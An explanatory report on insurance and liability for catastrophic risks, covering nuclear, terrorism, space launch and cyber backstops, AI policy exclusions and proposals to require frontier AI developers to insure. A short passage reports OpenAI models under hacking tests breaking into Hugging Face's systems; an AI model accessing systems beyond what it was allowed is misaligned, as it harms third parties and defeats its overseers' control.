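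The government's exit was only partial, because taxpayers no longer owe the top layer of compensation but the cap on the industry's liability remains, and victims may have to bear the losses above it. Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) notes that the Price-Anderson Act was not meant to be a permanent subsidy, yet Congress has never repealed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors. An article published by the Cato Institute, which favours smaller government, argues that the public should expect a better case for the cost of the industry's subsidies if they are to continue.

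The terrorism programme expires on a set date instead of phasing out gradually. Insurers sell most policies for a year at a time, so they can withdraw much faster than a utility can abandon a reactor. As each deadline approaches, lenders, builders and insurers can point to contracts that are about to lose their cover. Congress must then choose between immediate disruption and renewing a guarantee that appears to cost nothing, because the government has never paid a claim and charges no fee that would make the risk visible.

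In 2026 the House Financial Services Committee rejected, by 49 votes to 2, a proposal to speed up the withdrawal. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, reports that it would have extended the programme for only five years, raised the trigger to $250 million, cut the federal share from 80% to 70% and required a study of an annual fee. For an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1 billion of losses, the lower federal share would have raised the insurer's share of the losses from $360 million to $440 million.

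The federal share may shrink even without a new law, because deductibles rise with premiums while the programme's $100 billion cap stays fixed. The total that the private sector must bear before taxpayers subsidise a loss grew from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. If premiums keep growing at that pace, the private share will approach the cap within a few years, and most of the federal guarantee will be gone even if Congress keeps renewing the programme.

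## Space launch and cyber attacks as further tests

Since 1988, American companies that launch rockets commercially have had to insure against harm to the public, and the government has promised to help pay claims that exceed their insurance. Companies that could suffer or spread a cyberattack have no such general duty to insure, and the only federal backstop for their insurers is the terrorism programme, which few cyberattacks would trigger.

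### The maximum probable loss

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, sets a separate insurance requirement for each licence. It estimates the "maximum probable loss" from the launch, and the company must buy that much cover or show that it has equivalent funds. Under federal regulations (eCFR, *Determination of maximum probable loss*), the FAA has 90 days to produce the figure.

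The name is slightly misleading, because the figure leaves out the worst accidents. The FAA counts a loss from harm to the public only if its chance is at least 1 in 10 million per launch. The threshold is 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property, which the company must insure separately.

The FAA works out where debris could fall if a rocket failed, how many people it might hit and what their claims would cost. In 2012 the GAO found that the FAA was valuing each death or injury at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988.

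Suppose the FAA estimates that a launch has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing or injuring at least 40 people outside the launch site. At $3 million per casualty, and ignoring property damage, the maximum probable loss is $120 million. The launch might also have a 1 in 50 million chance of harming 200 people, at a cost of $600 million. The FAA disregards that accident because its probability is below the threshold.

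According to the eCFR, the company also never has to buy more than $500 million of cover for public claims, or whatever the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. This ceiling prevents the mandate from becoming a ban when insurers withdraw. The $500 million figure has not risen since 1988, and would now be about $1.4 billion if it had kept up with inflation.

The company, its customers, its contractors and the government also agree not to sue one another over their own losses, as a lawyer explains in Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018). The company's policy protects its contractors and customers against claims from the public, much like economic channelling in American nuclear law.

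### Above the insurance

The federal layer starts where the required insurance ends and was $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The table shows how three possible losses would be divided under the $120 million licence, assuming the federal promise applies and Congress provides the money.

| Claims from the public | Insurer pays | Government pays | Launch company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
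| $80 million | $80 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $120 million | $880 million | Nothing |
| $6 billion | $120 million | $4 billion | $1.88 billion |

The government can also pay from the first dollar if the policy has a standard exclusion for the cause of the accident. The eCFR allows this only if insurance for the excluded risk isn't available at reasonable rates.

The second assumption matters because the FAA has no fund to pay from. The President would have to send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress would have to appropriate the money. This is why the lawyer at Ground Based Space Matters puts "indemnification" in quotation marks. If Congress refused, the company in the second row would still owe the $880 million, because launch law does not cap its liability the way the Price-Anderson Act caps a reactor owner's.

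The promise also expires on a date that Congress has repeatedly moved. A 2015 law limited the promise to licences for which the FAA had received a complete application by September 30, 2025. A related insurance rule in the eCFR has the same date, unless Congress changes it. A licence based on a later application has the federal layer only if Congress has extended the promise.

Other governments have promised more. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* reported that China, France and Russia put no limit on their indemnities. It also found that no claim from the public had ever exceeded a private launch company's insurance, so no government had needed to pay.

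### How good is the estimate?

If the FAA's estimates are right, the federal promise costs almost nothing. The $600 million accident in the example would cost the government $480 million, but its chance of happening is 1 in 50 million, so the expected cost is less than $10 per launch. The promise is valuable mainly as protection in case the estimates are wrong.

A fairly small error in the estimated probability can change the insurance requirement a lot. If the chance of harming 200 people were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 50 million, the maximum probable loss would be $600 million and the company would have to buy $500 million of cover, more than four times as much. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is right, because at 200 launches a year, ten million launches would take 50,000 years. Engineers can test parts of the calculation, such as how debris spreads, but they have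 little data on how often a new rocket will fail.

The amount of cover also depends on the value placed on casualties. Adjusting the $3 million for inflation between 1988 and 2012 would have raised it to about $5.8 million, and raised the cover in the example from $120 million to about $233 million.

If the estimate is too low, the company saves on premiums, but taxpayers bear more of the risk, or victims do if Congress doesn't pay. If it is too high, the company has to buy insurance it doesn't need. In 2015 Congress told the FAA to consider both risks when evaluating its method, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the resulting report did not fully do so. The FAA (2021) later acknowledged to Congress that the accuracy of its method directly affects the chance that the government will have to pay.

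Still, I think this is a better way to set a mandate than the nuclear rule, which requires as much cover as insurers will sell. It at least ties the cover to the harm a particular launch could do. It works because a rocket can hit only a limited area and its debris follows known physics, neither of which is true of a computer attack.

### One attack, thousands of claims

Companies in different industries and countries often run the same software and rent computers from the same few suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in a common program can use it against every company that runs it, and malicious code can spread between companies on its own. According to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton 2026), three companies provide more than 60% of the world's cloud computing, and each had a significant outage in 2025. State insurance regulators warned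 that a frontier AI system had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser.

American insurers reported about $1.9 trillion of cyber policy limits to the Treasury in 2026. If an outage at one cloud provider led to claims on policies making up a fifth of that total, and the average claim came to 5% of the policy limit, insurers would owe $19 billion. That is about twice the $9.46 billion they collected for cyber insurance in 2025. Investors could absorb some of the loss through catastrophe bonds, but the industry placed just over $1.3 billion of cyber bonds that year.

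The NotPetya attack of June 2017 came closest to such an event. Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread from companies' Ukrainian offices through their global networks, destroying data. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which estimates losses for insurers, put the insured share at more than $3 billion. About 90% of that fell on policies not designed for cyberattacks, mainly property policies that neither mentioned nor excluded such attacks.

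### Merck and the war exclusion

The drug company Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers to NotPetya and claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Several of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that courts had applied such exclusions only to traditional warfare, and that insurers had not changed the wording despite knowing that governments carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in 2023, reasoning that an attack through accounting software on a company far from any fighting was not the kind of military action the exclusion described. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

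Insurers exclude war because it can damage much of what they cover at once. A government's cyberattack can do the same, so insurers had a reason to exclude it too, but their policy wording didn't clearly do so. They could have explicitly excluded such attacks from the start, but did so only after the Merck case.

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyber attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The requirement applied to all standalone cyber policies beginning in March 2023. Insurers can still cover other attacks by governments, such as a foreign intelligence service wiping one manufacturer's computers. But if an attack shuts down a national power grid, customers who lose their computers in the same attack may not be covered.

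These exclusions would not settle every case like Merck's. NotPetya did its worst damage in Ukraine, while many of Merck's computers were elsewhere. Some of the model clauses Lloyd's insurers use still cover computers outside the impaired country, but others don't.

Someone also has to establish that a government was responsible. Lloyd's requires policies to explain how the insurer and customer will decide this, but the evidence may be secret or incomplete. BENS, an American association of business executives concerned with national security, notes that Russia, China and Iran deliberately obscure their links to hackers (BENS, 2024). The US government did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until nearly eight months after the attack.

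### The American inquiry

GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) found that private insurers were excluding cyber warfare and infrastructure failures, and that the terrorism programme might not cover the resulting gap. GAO recommended that the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly assess whether the risk to critical infrastructure justified a federal insurance response, and both agencies agreed.

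The Treasury asked for comments that September and received 55 responses. In March 2023 President Biden's cybersecurity strategy committed the administration to assessing whether a backstop was needed. By November, a senior Treasury official had announced a "tentative conclusion" that any programme should deal only with catastrophic risk and leave ordinary claims to private insurers, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023).

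In a briefing the following February, the Federal Insurance Office (2024) said that it had finished the first phase and that the form of a federal response deserved further study. In May it held a conference on possible designs. Speakers generally agreed that uninsured catastrophic risk was growing, and one panel compared three forms of federal reinsurance. But the office also reported some support for a "wait and see" approach because the market was so new.

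Progress then slowed. In June 2025 the research institute RAND argued that the limits of private cover justified exploring federal support, and that the government needed better data on incidents (Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*). In March 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on how the terrorism programme could encourage cyber cover, a much narrower question than the GAO's. As of April, the Treasury had given the GAO no date for finishing its assessment, and both 2022 recommendations remained open.

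The Federal Insurance Office said in June 2026 that it was still monitoring the market. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed the terrorism programme's renewal but described cyber risk as unfinished business (Recamara, 2026: *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). In early October, the United States still had no separate cyber backstop.

### Why Congress has not built one

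Cyber insurance has not collapsed as terrorism insurance did after September 11, so Congress has faced less pressure to act. US cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026, even though the number of claims rose 20% in 2025. The association of state insurance regulators told the Treasury that it saw nothing like the broad shortage of terrorism cover that followed the 2001 attacks.

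Insurers have excluded some of the worst losses, so low prices don't show that companies can insure against a catastrophe. Hinton cites an estimate that insurance pays for only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. A backstop would close only part of that gap. Perhaps only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses buy any cyber cover, and federal reinsurance for insurers' largest losses would do little for the rest.

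Congress would also have to decide what triggers a payment. A rule based on the attacker's motive would leave out attacks by criminals, while a rule based on state involvement would depend on evidence that might take months to find. A rule based only on the size of the loss avoids both problems, but it would also cover accidents, and taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for a software company's mistake. One such accident happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The modelling firm CyberCube put the cost to insurers at up to $1.5 billion.

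If payment depended on who the attackers were, insurers across the market would be waiting for the same decision. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) warned the Treasury that the attackers' status would probably be ambiguous.

It is also unclear how large the commitment should be. According to Leader's Edge, an insurance magazine, the GAO collected estimates ranging from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion for a single severe incident. The FAA can calculate a maximum probable loss from a rocket's path and the population below it, but the probability of a cyberattack depends on what attackers choose to do.

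Officials also worried that federal money would weaken security. Suppose a company could spend $1 million a year to cut its annual chance of a $500 million shutdown from 1% to 0.5%. Without insurance, this would reduce its expected losses by $2.5 million a year. If government-backed insurance covered everything above the first $50 million, the company would save only $250,000 a year and might not spend the money. An insurer could charge companies with better security less, but it would have less reason to check their security if the government reimbursed most of its losses for free.

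GAO suggested making security requirements a condition of federal help and collecting money from everyone who benefits. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement to Congress, described an upfront fee and later recoupment as possible ways to protect taxpayers. Security rules would need frequent updating, though, and a company can meet all of them and still have its computers disabled by a supplier's mistake. The supplier may have little financial reason to prevent such mistakes, because software contracts often limit what it owes its customers.

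## What insurers will and will not cover for AI

Most of the insured cost of the NotPetya attack fell on policies that insurers hadn't designed for cyberattacks. Similarly, as of late 2026, businesses that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually have some cover for the harm it causes, but only because their ordinary policies don't mention it. Insurers have started to exclude AI from those policies. Some sell specialist cover instead, with limits far below what a large AI developer could owe.

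### Silent cover

Insurers call it "silent cover" when a policy neither names nor excludes a risk. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. The shop's general liability policy covers injuries to the public and has no clause about AI, so the insurer would probably have to pay, much as it would if an employee had given the advice.

Other policies may cover other AI losses. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy may cover a data breach, and a technology company's professional liability policy may cover a software failure. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says directors' insurance may cover claims that a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

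The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions, such as moving funds or changing software, with little human oversight. Three of the paper's authors work for Aon, so both figures probably come from the same estimate.

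The estimate can't be very precise, because insurers know little about how their customers use AI. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that insurers collected little data on AI use before selling a policy, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters nevertheless thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported having mature controls for autonomous agents. The surveys covered different things, but together they suggest that underwriters may be too confident.

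### The exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurers could use the exclusions from January 2026.

| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
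| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

The forms define generative AI broadly. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, applies the term to any machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including computer code. Most AI agents rely on language models, so they would probably meet this definition, but Verisk is still considering separate exclusions for agents.

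The words "arising out of" in CG 40 47 could also exclude claims in which AI played only a small part. If a builder uses a chatbot to check one calculation for a balcony that later collapses, the insurer might refuse the whole claim even though people did nearly all the work. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises customers to ask for wording that requires more than an incidental link to AI before the exclusion applies.

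Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports, so the builder's cyber policy probably wouldn't help the people on the balcony. A company could therefore hold both kinds of policy and have no cover for an injury its AI helped cause.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving any "actual or alleged use" of AI. A victim's lawyer might trigger that exclusion by alleging that the insured company had used AI, even if it had not.

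Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched state records for the exclusions. It found 4,078 records in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

The 2,369 records could all come from 48 insurers if an insurer that files one form in 50 places creates 50 records. The records cover several kinds of business insurance, although Bloomberg Law describes them all as general liability exclusions. A form in force is one that an insurer may add to its policies, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

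Insurers may not yet be using AI exclusions widely. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, CSIS reports. But AIG, one of the largest insurers to obtain the option, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and says it has no current plans to use the exclusion. According to Bloomberg Law, the rollout is limited, and policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data or professional services, which insurers might apply to AI claims. One specialist told Insurance Journal that wider use would probably follow the filings.

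Customers' brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer insisted. One of its specialists argues that AI is not a separate kind of risk but a technology that can cause familiar kinds of harm. This is a reasonable description of the chatbot and the balcony, but it fits less well when the same fault affects thousands of companies at once, which is what insurers say they fear most.

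Supporters of AI exclusions point to cyber insurance, which grew into a separate market after insurers removed cyber losses from general policies. But businesses could already buy cyber policies when those exclusions arrived, whereas Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-regulated insurer that would replace the coverage contractors lose under the AI exclusion forms.

### What specialist policies pay for

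The reinsurer Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018 and now offers limits of up to $50 million. It agrees with the customer how well an AI system should perform, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Suppose a lender insures a screening tool to wrongly approve no more than 2% of 10,000 loan applications. If the tool wrongly approves 3%, and each extra mistake costs the lender $20,000, a policy that covered the shortfall would pay $2 million for the 100 extra mistakes.

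This design avoids several of the usual problems because Munich Re can test the tool before setting a price and can later count the errors without proving negligence. But it works only where people agree on what counts as an error, and that agreement is much harder to reach for an agent that can do almost any office task.

Other policies cover a wider range of losses. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover, backed by Lloyd's insurers, for inaccurate or invented output, poor performance and breaches of regulation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, and its customers include ElevenLabs, which develops voice agents. Testudo, a British firm that launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI.

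The specialist policies also have gaps. Some cover only models the customer has listed, and only when they are used for their declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most modern language models. AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for those using a service such as ChatGPT.

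Insurers have a sensible reason for that restriction. They can inspect a model that the customer controls, but a customer who rents one from a company such as OpenAI can't show them how it works. Most businesses rent the models they use.

### Cover for the developers

OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI was also considering setting aside some of its investors' money for claims. Its rival Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. If a $300 million policy covered copyright claims, it would have paid a fifth of that settlement.

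When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in 2026, it told investors that its insurance had not fully covered the copyright settlement, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*. It also warned that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes a further warning that cover for some AI liabilities might be unavailable on reasonable terms, or at any price.

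Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can in IPO filings, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists are common. The warning about a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of what insurers would do. The copyright settlement is better evidence because it involved a gap in cover that has already cost Anthropic money.

OpenAI confidentially submitted its own registration documents to regulators in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so the filing gives the public no comparable account of its insurance.

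The head of Testudo says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. He has an interest in describing a shortage, but Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, also says insurers lack the capacity to cover these developers. The insurance industry has enough money to offer more, since large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for established risks such as property damage, but it isn't willing to risk that much on AI liability.

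OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using captives. A captive would let a developer set money aside in an orderly way and perhaps buy reinsurance, but it wouldn't by itself bring in money from outside the company.

Developers also pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If a company pays $200,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000. Developers make an exception for some intellectual property claims. The limit doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, so an injured member of the public could still sue the developer for the full amount.

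### The case that insurers are unprepared

Trout and colleagues give the most detailed warning about these gaps in a July 2026 paper. They report that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault at one of them could cause losses at thousands of companies. They also describe a possible catastrophe that would do about $100 billion of direct damage and then cost the American economy several trillion dollars.

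The larger figure, in the trillions, is an estimate of the losses from a panic rather than the harm that AI itself would do. Trout and colleagues describe a plausible scenario in which insurers suddenly withdraw AI cover, businesses stop adopting AI and investors pull out, much as the loss of terrorism insurance delayed construction after September 11. They also mention tighter regulation.

Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. His co-authors include academics and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Aon and the insurer QBE, though not all of them endorse every claim. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC's co-founder replied that uncertainty about liability was holding back the use of AI at larger companies.

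The suspicion seems most justified for AIUC's estimate that poor insurance could cost the American economy about $200 billion over a decade. AIUC started with an International Monetary Fund forecast that depends partly on a score for how prepared a country is for AI. It then compared a score of 0.71 with a score of 0.79 and attributed the difference to insurance. AIUC chose those scores itself, so it assumed that insurance has a large effect instead of measuring one.

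Other findings in the paper don't help to sell insurance. AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, citing a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. An insurer could therefore see fewer claims for each task AI performs and still face a greater risk of ruin.

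### Three kinds of AI loss

A 2025 insurance industry study tested generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability and found that it clearly failed three and raised concerns on five more. According to CSIS, the failures include the size of the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers. But judging AI as a whole groups together risks as different as bad advice from a chatbot and the collapse of a power grid.

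In *Understanding AI risk* (2026), Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, along with some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, failures that strike many organisations at once, extreme events with little history and losses with unclear responsibility are much harder to insure.

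The table applies Berliner's criteria to three kinds of loss. The judgments are approximate.

| Condition | Ordinary errors | One fault striking many users | Societal catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are random and independent | Mostly | No | No |
| An insurer could survive the largest loss | Yes, with policy limits | Only with low limits or exclusions | No, unless its share is small |
| The average loss is predictable | Partly | Poorly | No |
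| There are many policyholders | Yes | Yes, but they share a few suppliers | Few developers, many possible victims |
| Insurer and customer know about equally much | Only if the insurer tests the system | No, the developer knows far more | No, and even developers know little |
| Customers can afford an adequate premium | Probably | Doubtful for high limits | No, for full cover |
| The limits of cover are clear and acceptable | Often unclear | Clear exclusions leave large gaps | Far below the possible harm |
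| Law and public policy allow cover | Usually | Usually | Usually, but fines and deliberate harm raise problems |

Ordinary errors come closest to meeting the conditions. Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and an insurer could cover thousands of mistakes like that. A solar company is suing Google for much more, at least $110 million, over an AI search summary that it says defamed it. Policy limits let an insurer cover part of such a claim without risking insolvency.

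Insurers still have to estimate how often errors will happen. Reported AI incidents grew by 30% to 62% a year in the four databases Eling examined, but this partly reflects wider use of AI and better reporting. Past claims may also be a poor guide to new systems. The length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would be eight times longer by the end of a one-year policy. Eling recommends narrow cover, low limits and checks on how customers test and supervise their systems.

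Responsibility can be unclear even when only one victim suffers a loss. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100 million of computing power to help defend others. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. In a case like this, an insurer might ask whether the developer intended the act or whether the agent was a "user" under the policy, questions that older policies weren't written to address.

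A fault that affects many users is harder to cover, even if each user's loss is modest. Suppose an insurer collects $100,000 a year from each of 1,000 customers, and 300 of them rely on the same model. If a faulty update costs each of those 300 $2 million, the insurer owes $600 million, or six years of premiums.

The insurer could cap its payout at $250,000 per customer for faults in someone else's model. It would then owe $75 million, and customers would bear $525 million. Even if each customer recovered $200,000 in fees from the developer, they would still be $465 million short in total. Many insurers go further and exclude some failures by outside developers.

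Trout and colleagues point out that most companies that build products on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup should help after an outage, which is obvious to everyone. It helps less if the model keeps running and gives plausible but wrong answers, because a company won't switch until somebody notices the errors.

Insurers might eventually offer more cover for shared faults if they knew which customers relied on which models. They could then limit how many users of each model they insured, as a property insurer limits how many buildings it covers in one city. But three developers supply most of the market, which limits how widely insurers can spread the risk.

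Societal catastrophes include an AI-assisted biological attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of human control over an AI system. Trout and colleagues set the threshold for these at about $50 billion of damage and expect private insurers to provide almost no cover above it. They propose covering larger losses with an industry mutual and public money. Nobody has claims data for such events. Trout and colleagues are encouraged by nuclear insurers, who they say were pricing accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data. I find that record less encouraging than they do, because the premiums of 1981 implied far more major accidents than American reactors have had since.

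A $50 million policy would pay 0.05% of a $100 billion loss, and OpenAI's reported $300 million in cover would pay 0.3%. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could together absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that money would come from many insurers and policies. A single developer might not be able to buy nearly that much liability cover for its own accident.

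## Should AI developers be required to insure

As of mid-October 2026, no government appears to require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to insure against the harm their models could do to the public. Scholars have proposed two main ways to impose such a requirement. One borrows from nuclear law, and the other would use insurance to support lawsuits over accidents that could have been much worse. Two critics who have studied cyber insurance doubt that insurers would make developers more careful.

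### Nuclear rules for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes giving AI developers much the same liability as reactor operators. The rules would apply only to a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

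The developer alone would be liable for such an event, whether or not it had been careless. It could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent a catastrophe more cheaply than their customers can, especially as models act more independently and customers understand them less.

Nuclear law makes a reactor's operator liable and not its designer, whereas Trout would make an AI model's developer liable and protect the user. That makes sense when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can watch for misuse and switch the model off. The case is weaker when a utility connects an AI agent to its controls against the developer's advice. The utility wouldn't be liable to the public, so the developer would have to use its contracts to make the utility careful.

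Strict liability can also make consumers pay twice for insurance, a cost its supporters often overlook. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health cover. If the company that hurt them must insure the same injuries, consumers pay for that second policy through higher prices. This objection is stronger for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, which victims' own policies may exclude.

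Trout would cap a developer's liability well above what it could pay, so victims would lose little from the cap. He suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful. He also says that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but this is true only if the law requires insurance for everything a developer could owe. If the law requires only a $2 billion policy, the policy already limits what the insurer could pay, so a $200 billion cap on liability would hardly affect the premium.

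The proposal makes insurance compulsory partly because developers could not pay the damages from the worst accidents. Trout also worries about a "winner's curse", in which the developer that moves fastest is the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 billion loss, but one believes its chance is 0.1%. That developer will budget for an expected loss of $2 million a year instead of $20 million. If insurance were compulsory, both developers would pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

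### A broad mandate or a narrow one

In his December 2025 article, Trout compared two ways to write the mandate.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
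| Catastrophe exclusions | Allowed | Banned for the risks the law names |
| Captives | Allowed | Banned, if the developer insures only itself |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best |

Trout expects insurers to meet the broad mandate easily. Several would compete for the business, keep their policies small and wait to see from claims whether their prices were right. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), which would have little reason to challenge their decisions. Businesses would at least get clearer policies, because insurers would stop covering AI implicitly in other policies and start selling that cover separately.

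The narrow mandate would give an insurer a strong reason to study a developer before anything went wrong. Insurers told Trout that they give far more attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. With $2 billion at stake and only a handful of customers, an insurer could afford to hire engineers and test each developer's models. A ban on catastrophe exclusions would also make the insurer consider biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which it would otherwise leave out of the policy.

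I find the narrow version more convincing, but the best evidence that insurance improves safety comes from fuel tanks in Michigan and is of little use for catastrophes.

### What $2 billion of cover would cost

Trout's prices come from conversations with insurers. If the law required no more than a few hundred million dollars of cover, he thinks a few large insurers might sell it for 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. He expects they would stop offering it if the requirement were much above $500 million. The table applies his rates to three limits.

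| Policy limit | Premium at 6% | Premium at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $18 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $120 million | $200 million |

These rates are very high compared with cyber insurance, which typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, or $1 million to $10 million for $2 billion of cover.

Insurers could charge a rate of 6% to 10% even if they expected few disasters. An insurer that kept $2 billion ready for claims, and wanted the 8% return assumed in earlier examples, would have to charge about $148 million a year even if it was sure it would never pay a claim. A premium of $200 million would leave $56 million a year for claims, enough to cover a full loss about once every 36 years. A premium of $120 million would be too low to provide the 8% return unless the same capital also backed unrelated policies.

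Insurers can share capital in that way when each takes a small part of a $300 million policy. Sharing capital is harder when four developers each need $2 billion, because insurers would have to find $8 billion for risks that might share a cause. The same insurers may also cover thousands of businesses that use those developers' models. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that led to many claims at once.

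Extra cover usually gets cheaper per dollar as the limit rises, because large losses are rarer than small ones, but that might not happen with this policy, which would pay only for catastrophes. A catastrophe that used up the first $300 million would probably use up the whole $2 billion, so the real price could well be above 10%, if any insurer offered the cover. Trout agrees that premiums would be high but thinks the major developers could afford them.

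The mandate would also make much less difference for a rich developer than for a poor one. Suppose each causes $100 billion of harm and carries a $2 billion policy. The policy raises what victims can collect from $50 billion to $52 billion if the developer has $50 billion to lose, and from $500 million to $2.5 billion if it has only $500 million. For the largest developers, the case for a mandate rests mostly on whether insurers would make them more careful, because the policy adds little to what victims could already collect.

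### An industry mutual or a compulsory pool

If nobody will sell the policy, a mandate would stop AI development, a result Trout wants to avoid and calls a "pyrrhic victory". His preferred solution is for developers to form a mutual and insure one another. Premiums should be lower because a mutual returns any surplus to its members. The members could also lend the mutual engineers who understand the models, and share the cost of safety research that no single developer wants to pay for.

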